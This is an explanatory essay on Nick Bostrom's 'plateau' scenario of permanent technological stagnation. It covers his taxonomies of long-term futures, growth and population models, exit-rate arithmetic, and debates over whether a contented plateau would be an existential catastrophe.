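# Bostrom's plateau scenario: could civilization stagnate permanently below its potential?

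## What is the plateau scenario?

The plateau is one of several possible long-term futures for humanity. In it, technology stops advancing for good while civilization carries on, and the basic terms of human life never change very much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, described the scenario in a paper that he circulated in 2007 and published two years later. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted the possible futures of the species into four families:

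- Extinction: humanity dies out and leaves no meaningful successor.
- Recurrent collapse: global civilization breaks down, rebuilds itself and breaks down again, in a cycle that repeats indefinitely.
- Plateau: technological capability levels off permanently, and the human condition stays recognizably human.
- Posthumanity: technological or economic development changes the human condition radically.

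Bostrom draws these scenarios as lines on a graph of technological development over time. A band across the middle marks the human condition. The line for recurrent collapse oscillates inside the band, the line for a plateau stays flat inside it, and the line for posthumanity rises above it. He warns that a higher line does not necessarily mean a better future.

The plateau concerns technology and its effects on life in general, and political systems could stop changing without such a plateau. Bostrom's example is Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government. Bostrom points out that this could be true even if almost everything else about human life had changed.

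### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom uses "technology" to mean all the useful know-how that people can pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. In his Technological Completion Conjecture, he proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively cease.

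Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box of finite volume. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring. A capability that nobody prioritizes will come late, either by an indirect route or once better instruments have made the direct route require very little effort.

Bostrom thinks that the laws of physics permit both a posthuman condition and the technologies that would bring one about. If he is right, a civilization that stays below that condition forever because it lacks the technology must never develop some important capability that was possible. Under the conjecture, that can happen only if development efforts effectively cease. Anyone who expects this kind of plateau must therefore expect more than a slowdown, because even slow development would eventually produce the missing capability.

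The alternative is to reject the conjecture, which Bostrom says could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or nobody might ever develop some technology that is within reach, even though research in general continues. He has no proof against either possibility, and he allows that a reader might find the general idea behind the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true.

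Having a capability is also different from using it, as Bostrom notes. A society might know how to give people thousand-year lives but prefer not to. Its technology has not stalled, because its research is complete, but its daily life might look just like life on a plateau. It is not obvious where such a society fits in the 2009 scheme.

### Two trajectories below one ceiling

The plateau scenario has two versions. In the static view, development stops at or near today's level. In the other version, technological capability grows well past today's level but levels off before it fundamentally changes the human condition. Bostrom focuses more on what might cause this later levelling-off because he thinks the static view is implausible on its face.

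The ceiling over both is the posthuman condition. In the 2009 paper, a civilization has reached it once at least one of the following is true:

- The population exceeds one trillion.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large share of people have cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations beyond today's human maximum.
- Most people have nearly complete control over their sensory input, most of the time.
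- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as any of these.

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. Its numerical thresholds are high. A trillion people is about 150 times the 6.6 billion alive when he wrote, and 500 years is more than seven times the average life expectancy of 67 that he gives. But a world needs to meet only one item to qualify. It could do so if otherwise ordinary people spent most of their time in fully controllable virtual reality, or if drugs had made psychological suffering rare. A civilization on a permanent plateau would never meet any of the items, including the open-ended last one.

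People on Bostrom's plateau could physically advance further. He writes that physical impossibility is not a plausible reason for either trajectory, so the halt must have another cause, such as a special kind of technical difficulty or a decision to stop. A common summary gets this wrong. EA Forum's *Long-term future*, a topic page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the plateau as a level "beyond which no further advancement is feasible." A civilization with nothing feasible left to invent would instead be close to the top of the graph.

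### The case against the static view

Bostrom cites Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about the eighteenth century nearly everyone expected material conditions to stay the same. Technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Bostrom gives three reasons for finding this static view implausible now.

The first is timing. If the static view is right, humanity has arrived at its final condition just when change is exceptionally fast. Bostrom quotes the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who says the past six generations brought the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. Later in the paper, while discussing a different question, Bostrom mentions that Smil also considers the 1880s the most innovative decade of all. If so, the pace of invention may have peaked long ago, and the modern era's overall speed is weaker evidence about where the pace is heading.

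A second reason is that people can already foresee technologies that would give them important new capacities. Bostrom lists virtual reality, surveillance and data mining, drugs that adjust mood and character, cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The most striking example is control over aging, since someone who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. He asks doubters whether they think such technologies are impossible or just slow to arrive, and whether they would still not exist in 10,000 years. This is probably the best of the three reasons, because the static view is right only if none of these prospects is ever realized, and the argument does not depend on growth rates.

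The remaining reason is economic growth. Bostrom wrote that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Growing sevenfold in the 43 years from 2007 takes about 4.6% a year, since 1.046^43 is roughly 7. To check this against growth so far, one can compound the yearly world growth rates in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The result depends on whether one converts national outputs at purchasing-power parities, which adjust for local prices, or at market exchange rates.

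| | Growth per year | World output in 2025 (2007 = 1) | World output in 2050 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevenfold path | 4.6% | 2.26 | 7.0 |
| Actual, purchasing-power parities | 3.2% | 1.76 | 3.8 |
| Actual, market exchange rates | 2.5% | 1.56 | 2.9 |

So the world is well behind. Even on the more generous measure, it would have to grow about 5.7% a year from 2025 to be seven times richer by 2050. The IMF expects 3.1% growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

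The projection itself may account for part of the gap. World Bank figures on IndexMundi's *World* page show world GDP rising from $10.9 trillion in 1960 to $84.6 trillion in 2019, in constant dollars at official exchange rates. Taking out the IMF's market-rate growth for 2008 to 2019 leaves about 3.8% a year for 1960 to 2007. If that pace had continued, the world would have been only about five times richer by 2050. This is a rough check, because the postwar figure could be higher at purchasing-power parities, but it suggests that growth has slowed since 2007 and that the sevenfold figure was also on the high side.

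None of this supports the static view, which predicts an end to the growth trend, because the trend has continued. An economy growing at 3.2% a year doubles every 22 years, close to the doubling time of about 20 years that Bostrom gives for the world economy since the Industrial Revolution. At 3.2%, the world would become seven times richer around 2069, about two decades later than forecast.

Output is an imperfect measure of technological capability, though, and much of the growth since 2007 looks like catching up, which makes the evidence less favourable to Bostrom. Emerging and developing Asia grew by an average of 7.2% a year from 2008 to 2017, while the advanced economies averaged 1.3%. In the advanced economies, which have less to gain from copying existing techniques, output per person rose by only about 21% in the 18 years to 2025, or roughly 1% a year. This slow growth slightly supports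 the view that technology will level off later, but because it is still growth, it doesn't support the view that technology has already levelled off.

### From "crunch" to "plateauing"

Bostrom had written about permanent stalling before, calling it a "crunch." In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described four classes of threat that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch," human life continues but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a posthuman civilization that gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

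Two of the causes he listed for a crunch lead directly to the later plateau scenario. One is a misguided world government or some other "static social equilibrium" that stops technological progress. He observed that many places had stagnated or regressed for long periods, and that progress may be less inevitable than it looks. The other is "technological arrest," in which reaching a posthuman world proves permanently too difficult. He judged a crunch much less likely than a bang, but said a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to examine crunches more closely. Growth since 2007 is at most a weak reason to do so.

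The crunch category included both societies that stand still and societies that fall back to a primitive level and never recover. In 2009 Bostrom separated these. He made recurrent collapse its own family, kept the flat trajectories under the plateau, and mostly dropped collapse without any recovery, because he found it hard to think of a plausible one that humanity would survive. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, then regrouped unrecovered collapse, plateauing and recurrent collapse as subclasses of "permanent stagnation."

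The regrouping also introduced a new threshold, technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Permanent stagnation now means that humanity survives but never reaches this threshold. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and run emulations of whole brains on computers. It need not do these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily. "Humanity" here covers all Earth-originating intelligent life, so a civilization of machines descended from ours could stagnate too. The 2013 paper has a separate class, "flawed realization," for cases where humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of the value it could have had.

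Applying the three sets of definitions to the same imaginary cases shows how much the boundaries moved.

| Permanent state of the world | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2009 | Bostrom 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stays near today's level | Crunch | Plateau | Permanent stagnation |
| A trillion unenhanced people, with technology far below its limits | Crunch | Posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
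| Enhanced people who live 600 years, with technology far below its limits | Posthumanity, possibly a shriek | Posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Enhanced people with mature technology, under a tyranny that wastes it | Shriek | Posthumanity | Flawed realization |

The trillion unenhanced people count as posthuman under the 2009 definition but not the 2002 one, because Bostrom first reserved "posthumanity" for technologically enhanced beings and later required only a radical change in the human condition, however it comes about. The enhanced people with 600-year lives are the more important case. They have passed the 2009 ceiling but will never reach the 2013 one, so only the 2013 scheme counts them as stagnant. Their situation is much less obviously a catastrophe than that of people stuck near today's level.

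The higher ceiling also affects how likely stagnation is. In 2009 Bostrom argued that if a regime blocked research through mind control or intensive global surveillance, those methods might change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman, and so not as a plateau. In 2013 he uses such a regime as his example of how plateauing might come about, and names ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as tools that could make it impossible to overthrow. The newer definition allows this, since a world can be very strange and still be far from technological maturity.

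## What could stop technological development, and could the halt last?

Bostrom considers whether the laws of nature, technical difficulty or human choice might permanently hold technology below the posthuman level. He thinks none of them is likely to do so.

### Natural limits and technical difficulty

Bostrom deals only briefly with natural laws. He judges that physics permits a posthuman condition, relying on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom notes that researchers still disagree about whether manufacturing with molecular machines, which Drexler proposed, is feasible. But to prevent a posthuman condition, physics would have to rule out every item on the posthuman list, and some seem physically possible. For example, life expectancy would be at least 500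 years if people kept the death rate of today's 20-year-olds, so the open question is whether medicine can keep the rate that low as they age.

Technical difficulty could halt development permanently only if the problem couldn't be broken down into feasible steps. For example, every path to a posthuman condition might require enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. If a long series of feasible steps does lead there, humanity will still reach a posthuman condition, but later.

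Some writers have argued for barriers of roughly this sort. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safety mechanism adds complexity and so creates new ways to fail. Hiring more guards, for instance, also gives an attacker more insiders to recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom calls such arguments problematic without saying what is wrong with them. His main reply is that a barrier in one field isn't enough, because biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and any other route would all have to be blocked.

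That reply is strong if the barriers are independent. If each of three routes had a 50% chance of being blocked, the chance that all three were blocked would be only 12.5%. The reply is much weaker if a single cause could block every route. Bostrom considers one such cause, adapted from Joseph Tainter's theory of why societies collapse. Tainter argues that societies solve their supply problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and other kinds of complexity, until the additions use more resources than they provide. Bostrom objects that the theory would need changes to predict stagnation instead of collapse. He also doubts that posthuman technologies require a much more complex society than today's.

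Another possible common cause is that bottlenecks multiply as the world grows more complex. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, draw on economists' work to sketch a future that stagnates this way. In their scenario, a sector that innovates slowly holds back every sector that depends on it, which creates further bottlenecks. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity is halving about every 13 years.

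The usual explanation for falling research productivity is that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If that is right, productivity falls more slowly when progress slows, so a constant number of researchers would never stop advancing, although each advance would take longer than the one before. If productivity instead kept halving on the same schedule regardless of progress, a constant research effort would yield only a limited amount of further growth. On the usual explanation, then, this evidence does not refute Bostrom's reply, provided that there are always enough people to do the research.

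### Relinquishment

Humanity might also choose to stop, or develop institutions and attitudes that block further research without anyone intending it. Bostrom sets four hurdles for an explanation of this kind:

- Motive: enough people must become unwilling to go on, against what now looks like an inexorable process of innovation.
- Reach: the halt must be worldwide, and leave no country or underground movement able to continue.
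- Permanence: nobody must overturn the policy, even over tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Side effects: whatever brings about the motive, reach and permanence must not itself create a posthuman condition.

A motive for stopping technological development is probably the easiest condition to meet. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement coming to dominate the world, and compared the result to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In 2013 he described a danger that could also motivate people who like technology. Someone might discover an easy way to cause immense destruction, with no effective defence against it. Civilization might then survive only by monitoring everyone or suppressing the knowledge, and he warned that such measures could themselves lead to permanent stagnation under a repressive regime. A ban on a few dangerous lines of research would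 cause a plateau only if it spread to everything that leads to a posthuman condition.

Halting development everywhere and permanently is much harder, because a single exception is enough to restart it. A country that secretly continued its research could expect to gain an advantage over the countries that had stopped, so the temptation to do this would grow the longer the others kept their word.

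The obvious tools for preventing this are surveillance and control over people's minds. How much the hurdle about side effects excludes depends on which tools are used. A government that only watched and punished people would meet none of the specific conditions on the posthuman list. A government that kept its subjects contented with drugs might meet the condition about psychological suffering, and its world would then count as posthuman even if it changed little afterwards. The hurdle therefore excludes some static worlds from the plateau scenario only by classifying them as posthuman, and those worlds could still happen.

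### A shrinking population

Development could also stop without anyone deciding to stop it, if too few people were left to have new ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Stanford economist Jones (2022) models what happens to living standards when the population declines indefinitely. Jones points out that women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two.

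In the model, people have ideas in the course of their work, so a larger population produces more of them. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows. In a simple version, the growth rate of knowledge A is proportional to N·A^(−β), where N is the population and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the population shrinks at a rate η, and knowledge is growing at a rate g at the start, then knowledge approaches a ceiling:

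A* = A₀(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

Knowledge has a ceiling because the amount of work still to come is finite. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 1% a year will live only about 800 billion more person-years. Case studies suggest that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is about 3. If knowledge is now growing by 1% a year (g) and the population is shrinking by 1% a year (η), knowledge levels off at 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times its present level, and income per person levels off with it. Allowing for researchers duplicating each other's work raises the ceiling to about 1.9 times. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, the ceiling would be only 2.7 times the present level.

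Jones says in the first two cases knowledge gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. Those figures fit his formula if the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the formula gives about 49 to 73 years.

He also finds that a society can wait too long to respond. He imagines a planner who chooses the birth rate that is best for a typical family and its descendants, taking into account that more people will have more ideas. If the planner takes over early, population and income grow forever. But once there is a great deal of knowledge and few people, extra children add almost nothing to knowledge, so the planner loses that reason for wanting them and lets the population dwindle, even though people could still have larger families. In his main example, the turning point comes when productivity growth has fallen to 0.1% a year. If productivity growth starts at 1%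 a year and the population falls by 0.5% a year, that point is about 240 years away by his equations.

This is a route to stagnation, but not obviously to a permanent plateau. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1% a year would fall to one person in about 2,300 years, so the scenario ends in extinction unless the decline stops. If it does stop, knowledge in the model starts to grow without limit again, though very slowly. With β at 3 and a population that stayed at its initial size, knowledge would be less than seven times its initial level after 10,000 years. Jones mentions that knowledge could stop growing entirely in a small, stable population, because in an influential growth model by Paul Romer, research stops when the market is too small to make it profitable. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years,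 although Kremer thought such cases mattered little for the world as a whole.

In a shorter 2009 chapter, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom replies to the idea of endless decline by arguing that present-day family sizes are not in evolutionary equilibrium. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, selection would favour people with a strong desire for children and an aversion to contraception. Culture could produce the same result faster. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women averaged nine children and which kept growing even though many members left.

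Such a group could start very small. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to communities that grow by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 1% a year. The two populations would be equal in size after about 300 years. For the decline to last, every such group would have to stop having large families, which seems unlikely. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he lists selection for high fertility among the reasons his model might not come true, along with much lower mortality and AI that helps produce ideas. Still, selection might restore the number of people without restoring the number of researchers, since Bostrom expects it to work against long educations too.

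### Could a plateau last forever?

Suppose that development stops anyway. Bostrom's other argument is that the halt probably wouldn't last, because a civilization that stays on a plateau has to avoid leaving it in every period, in either direction. The exit rate is the chance that it leaves in a given century if it is still there when the century begins. If the exit rates in successive centuries are q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance of still being on the plateau after n centuries is

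(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Even a small chance of leaving the plateau each century makes a very long halt unlikely. If that chance is 1% per century, the probability that civilization is still on the plateau is 37% after 10,000 years and 0.004% after 100,000 years.

The exit rate need not stay constant. A static society might become more stable as its institutions settled and its people forgot that life had ever been different. Whether the halt could be permanent would then depend on how fast the exit rate falls. The table compares three patterns, where t is the number of the century. The rates are illustrations, not estimates.

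| Exit rate in century t | Still on the plateau after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

In the middle row, the exit rate falls towards zero, but the civilization is still certain to leave eventually. The successive chances of staying are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product of the first n is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. In the bottom row, the rate falls so quickly that most of the chance of leaving comes early, and the civilization has an even chance of never leaving. In general, a civilization can have some chance of staying forever only if its future exit rates add up to a finite total.

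Bostrom states this condition in words, but he applies it to recurrent collapse. Unless the chance of breaking out of the cycle falls to zero fast enough, he writes, the pattern will eventually end "with probability one." He says only that the chance of staying within the plateau's range shrinks as the period gets longer. This claim is weaker because a chance can keep shrinking without approaching zero, as in the bottom row. He thinks a plateau might be somewhat more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, since a plateau is compatible with complete stasis.

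### A regime with no competitors

Bostrom has in mind a very stable political system that chooses to preserve the status quo and has much greater powers of surveillance and population control than any government has today. This fits awkwardly with his own hurdle about side effects. The exception works best for a regime that controls what people do but leaves human nature and experience much as they are.

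The shorter chapter explains why such a regime might last when earlier static societies did not. Bostrom writes that when a country stopped its own growth in the past, other countries kept developing until they were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would have no outside competitor. New technologies for surveillance and law enforcement might also protect it from revolt. It could even control the direction of human evolution, which would keep high-fertility groups from counteracting a population decline.

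Every static society so far has had neighbours or been reachable by outsiders, so the fact that none lasted is weak evidence about whether a world government could maintain a halt. But competition is only one cause of change. A singleton could still split over who should rule next, run short of resources or decide to end the halt.

Even a small probability of a truly locked regime makes a large difference in the long run. Suppose, again as an illustration, that someone gives 5% credence to an exit rate of zero and 95% to an exit rate of 1% per century. After 10,000 years, the chance of still being on the plateau is about 40%, and the locked case accounts for only an eighth of that. After 100,000 years, the chance is about 5%, and the locked case accounts for nearly all of it. Showing that ordinary plateaus end would therefore barely lower this person's estimate for the very long run. Lowering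 it substantially would require a reason to think that locked regimes are impossible or very unlikely to arise.

A regime confined to Earth only has to last as long as the planet stays habitable, so its exit rate can be slightly above zero. Bostrom puts that limit at perhaps a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have an even chance of lasting that long at a constant rate, the regime would need an exit rate of about 1 in 14 million per century. The asteroid that Bostrom links to the extinction of the dinosaurs struck 65 million years ago. One such impact in that time suggests a rate of roughly 1 in 650,000 per century, about twenty times too high, so the regime would have to keep its asteroid defences working throughout. It would also need protection against every other natural disaster and all of its own mistakes, using technology that it had decided not to improve.

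Nobody has measured exit rates for worlds like these, so simulations have to assume them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in which a civilization collapses if it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes. Two of the futures, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden," come close to a plateau, with technology growing by only 10% and 20% over the millennium. Neither collapses, because the researchers set both the disaster rate and the use of resources to zero. They gave "Big Brother is Watching," an authoritarian world short of resources, a disaster rate of 0.3% a year, or about 26% per century. That future is the most like Bostrom's stable regime, and at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a disaster, even if its resources never ran out.

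## Would a permanent plateau be an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone on it lived well. Mature technology would let people create far more value from the same matter and energy, and space colonization would give them far more of both. A civilization that never reached technological maturity would miss out on all of that.

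### The size of the loss

Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^18 more years of human life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If people also settled other planets, he puts the minimum at 10^34 years, assuming one star in a thousand has a planet that could support as many people for as long. If minds ran mainly on computers, the minimum would be 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of normal length.

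| Possible future | Years of life | Share that a billion people on a billion-year plateau would have |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 10^18 | All of it |
| Biological humans settle other planets | 10^34 | 1 part in 10^16 |
| Minds run on computers | 10^54 | 1 part in 10^36 |

Bostrom uses the Earth-only figure to argue that extinction would be an enormous loss even on conservative assumptions. It doesn't show the same for a plateau, because a billion-year plateau would include all the lives the figure counts. Those lives might be worse than further progress would have allowed, but extinction would prevent them altogether. The claim that a plateau is about as bad as extinction therefore depends on space settlement or computer minds.

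The argument doesn't require much confidence in either. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^34 years of life is worth 10^22 years in expectation, 10,000 times the plateau's total. Bostrom acknowledges that reasoning from extremely small chances raises unresolved problems.

In this calculation, Bostrom also assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He says these assumptions could be relaxed.

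How much a plateau would lose also depends on how long a mature civilization would survive. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who do such calculations often ignore background risk. If a mature civilization had a 1% chance of extinction every century, it would last 10,000 years on average, which is too short to cross the galaxy even at the speed of light. Bostrom expects the risk to be much lower after maturity, because no disaster on a single planet could destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies, and fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover. If he is wrong, a plateau would mean losing much less.

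### Would a contented plateau count?

Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation is purely descriptive, so a just, happy and sustainable world that never reached technological maturity would qualify. Identifying a flawed realization, by contrast, requires judging how much value humanity has wasted.

Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. In 2002 he had treated extinction differently, writing that if it really were better not to exist, voluntary human extinction should not count as an existential disaster.

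The descriptive definition fits awkwardly with the rest of the 2013 paper. Bostrom's general definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, which requires a judgment about value. He also says existential risks have at least "crushing" severity, meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People on a contented plateau might live better than people do today. Their quality of life would be drastically reduced only compared with what mature technology could have offered. Someone who rejects that comparison can accept that the plateau is permanent stagnation but deny that it is a catastrophe.

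In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) leaves more room for that judgment. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A contented plateau doesn't fit easily into any of these. Ord allows that most people in a dystopia might want it, but calling a contented plateau a dystopia assumes that it lacks most of what matters.

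The answer depends on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether it could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Her counterexample is a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, but humanity will very probably never reach it. Greaves concludes that a useful definition has to be equivalent to one in terms of expected value, which weights the value of each future by its probability.

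On that approach, how bad a plateau is depends on how far it lowers the chance of a much better future. Suppose that humanity has a 60% chance of reaching a good form of maturity, and that the value of life on the plateau is negligible by comparison. A plateau that lowers the chance to 50% destroys a sixth of the expected value, while one that lowers it to 1% destroys about 98%.

### Permanent and temporary plateaus

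A plateau can be an existential catastrophe even if it eventually breaks, as Bostrom's exit-rate argument suggests it would. In a note in his 2013 paper, he addresses the similar problem of recurrent collapse, explaining that the cycle isn't strictly never-ending but goes on for a very long time and ends in extinction before humanity has ever reached maturity. By the same reasoning, a plateau is catastrophic if it ends in extinction before maturity, but only a delay if development resumes and succeeds.

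Bostrom considers delay a minor loss. A mature civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain, so he calls a delay of several million years before humanity starts using them well "brief."

How a plateau ends therefore matters more than how long it lasts. Suppose a civilization on a plateau has a 0.9% chance per century of resuming development and a 0.1% chance of going extinct. Its chance of eventually resuming development is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, after an average wait of about 10,000 years. If both per-century chances were 100 times smaller, the wait would average about a million years, but the chance of eventually resuming would still be 90%.

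In a passage quoted in the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Ord says that dystopias must end eventually, but that they make extinction or collapse much more likely, relative to recovery, than before. The post concludes that the idea of a "permanent" state is superfluous. On this view, a state matters because of how it changes humanity's later prospects.

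### Is a plateau safe?

Bostrom thinks that stopping could be dangerous, even if it looks cautious, and that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, and it can drift in space for a very long time, but in mid-air its fuel will soon run out. If it cuts its thrust until it only just hovers, it stays in one place for longer and then crashes. It does better to burn fuel fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. But Bostrom admits that nobody knows humanity's equivalent of the best rate of fuel consumption, which engineers can calculate for a rocket.

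Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, also doubt that humanity can stay where it is. Their "status quo trajectories" are broader than the static view, because they allow current trends to continue as long as nothing changes radically. They think civilization is more likely to die out or transform. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and mass extinctions have been frequent enough that today's civilization is unlikely to last a billion years. They concede they may be underestimating its durability, but think people living in it are at least as likely to overestimate it.

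Man-made risks could end a plateau much sooner. Bostrom mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. A civilization that faced that risk every year would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Economic growth might lower the risk. In the model in *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020), growth first creates dangers, but as people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption and spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves the chance of long-run survival, because the safer period arrives sooner. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be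 unavoidable if risk increases strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first set aside spending on safety and look only at time. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, then

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the probability of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Moving through the same levels faster means spending less time at each one. Suppose that humanity has to get through a dangerous period of 200 years, with a risk of 0.2% a year, before technology makes it safe. Its chance of survival is about 67%. If it develops twice as fast, the chance rises to 82%. If it stops halfway, the chance falls towards zero as time passes. But if no safe level exists, it is doomed at any speed.

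They then add policy by letting people choose what fraction x of their maximum possible consumption, A, to consume, giving up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α·x^β, where α is positive and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology raises A, so it raises the risk if people keep consuming the same fraction. But if people keep consumption fixed at C, then x = C/A and the risk is proportional to C^β·A^(α−β), which falls as technology improves. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling A halves the risk. On a plateau A never changes, so the risk could approach zero only if consumption did too.

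That result assumes that nothing else improves safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policies and safety tools get better over time regardless of the general level of technology. The yearly risk is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If A stayed at 1, cumulative risk would be 1 and the chance of survival 37%. If A grew in proportion to 1+t or faster, cumulative risk would be infinite and the chance of survival zero. A plateau could therefore be the safer choice for a society that kept learning to govern itself better without new technology.

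A plateau could also be safer if the main danger comes from developing new technologies and not from having them. Jones, who modelled the shrinking population, has compared such research to Russian roulette. A society that stops experimenting avoids the remaining risks, whereas one that speeds up only faces them sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that studies of the tradeoff between growth and risk have usually treated stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that this is a mistake if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

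The argument that wealth leads to safety has a weakness, which the researcher Carl Shulman raised about Aschenbrenner's original model in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model treats safety policy as a single decision for the whole world, but rival countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, however rich they are. A world government that enforced a plateau would at least avoid that problem.

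The argument that a plateau is unsafe is strong for very long plateaus but uncertain for short ones. All of these models are compatible with a pause of a few decades to improve safety, but a civilization that halted until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable would need nearly perfect protection from catastrophe.

### Disagreements about value

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the concept of existential risk itself. They argue that the usual definitions build in three contested views: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximize the sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism. Their example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme counts that future as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people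 to find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. The objection is fair, since Bostrom describes his classes of existential catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness."

Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on the question. Cremer and Kemp reply that this doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential without first having some idea of what it is.

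They propose studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. Whether a contented plateau is good enough would then be a question for ethics. The safety argument would still hold, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "existential catastrophe" only for extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. By that definition a happy plateau isn't a catastrophe, but it would eventually lead to one if the yearly risk of catastrophe stayed above some fixed level greater than zero.

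The separation matters most for people who give no weight to those who might never exist. For them, the 10^34 years of life that a plateau prevents are no loss. Sudden extinction would kill everyone alive, while a plateau kills nobody. Bostrom replies that people in a mature civilization could have unlimited lifespans, so even someone who cares only about existing people should care about how that civilization uses resources in the long run. But this reply applies only to people who live to see maturity. For people alive today, a delay of 10,000 years would be as bad as a permanent halt, so on this view Bostrom's "brief" delays are no longer a minor loss.

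The treatment of animals could also change the answer. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and say that factory farming might make the world's total value negative. If so, a plateau that kept factory farms forever could be worse than extinction, though cultured meat might end the practice.

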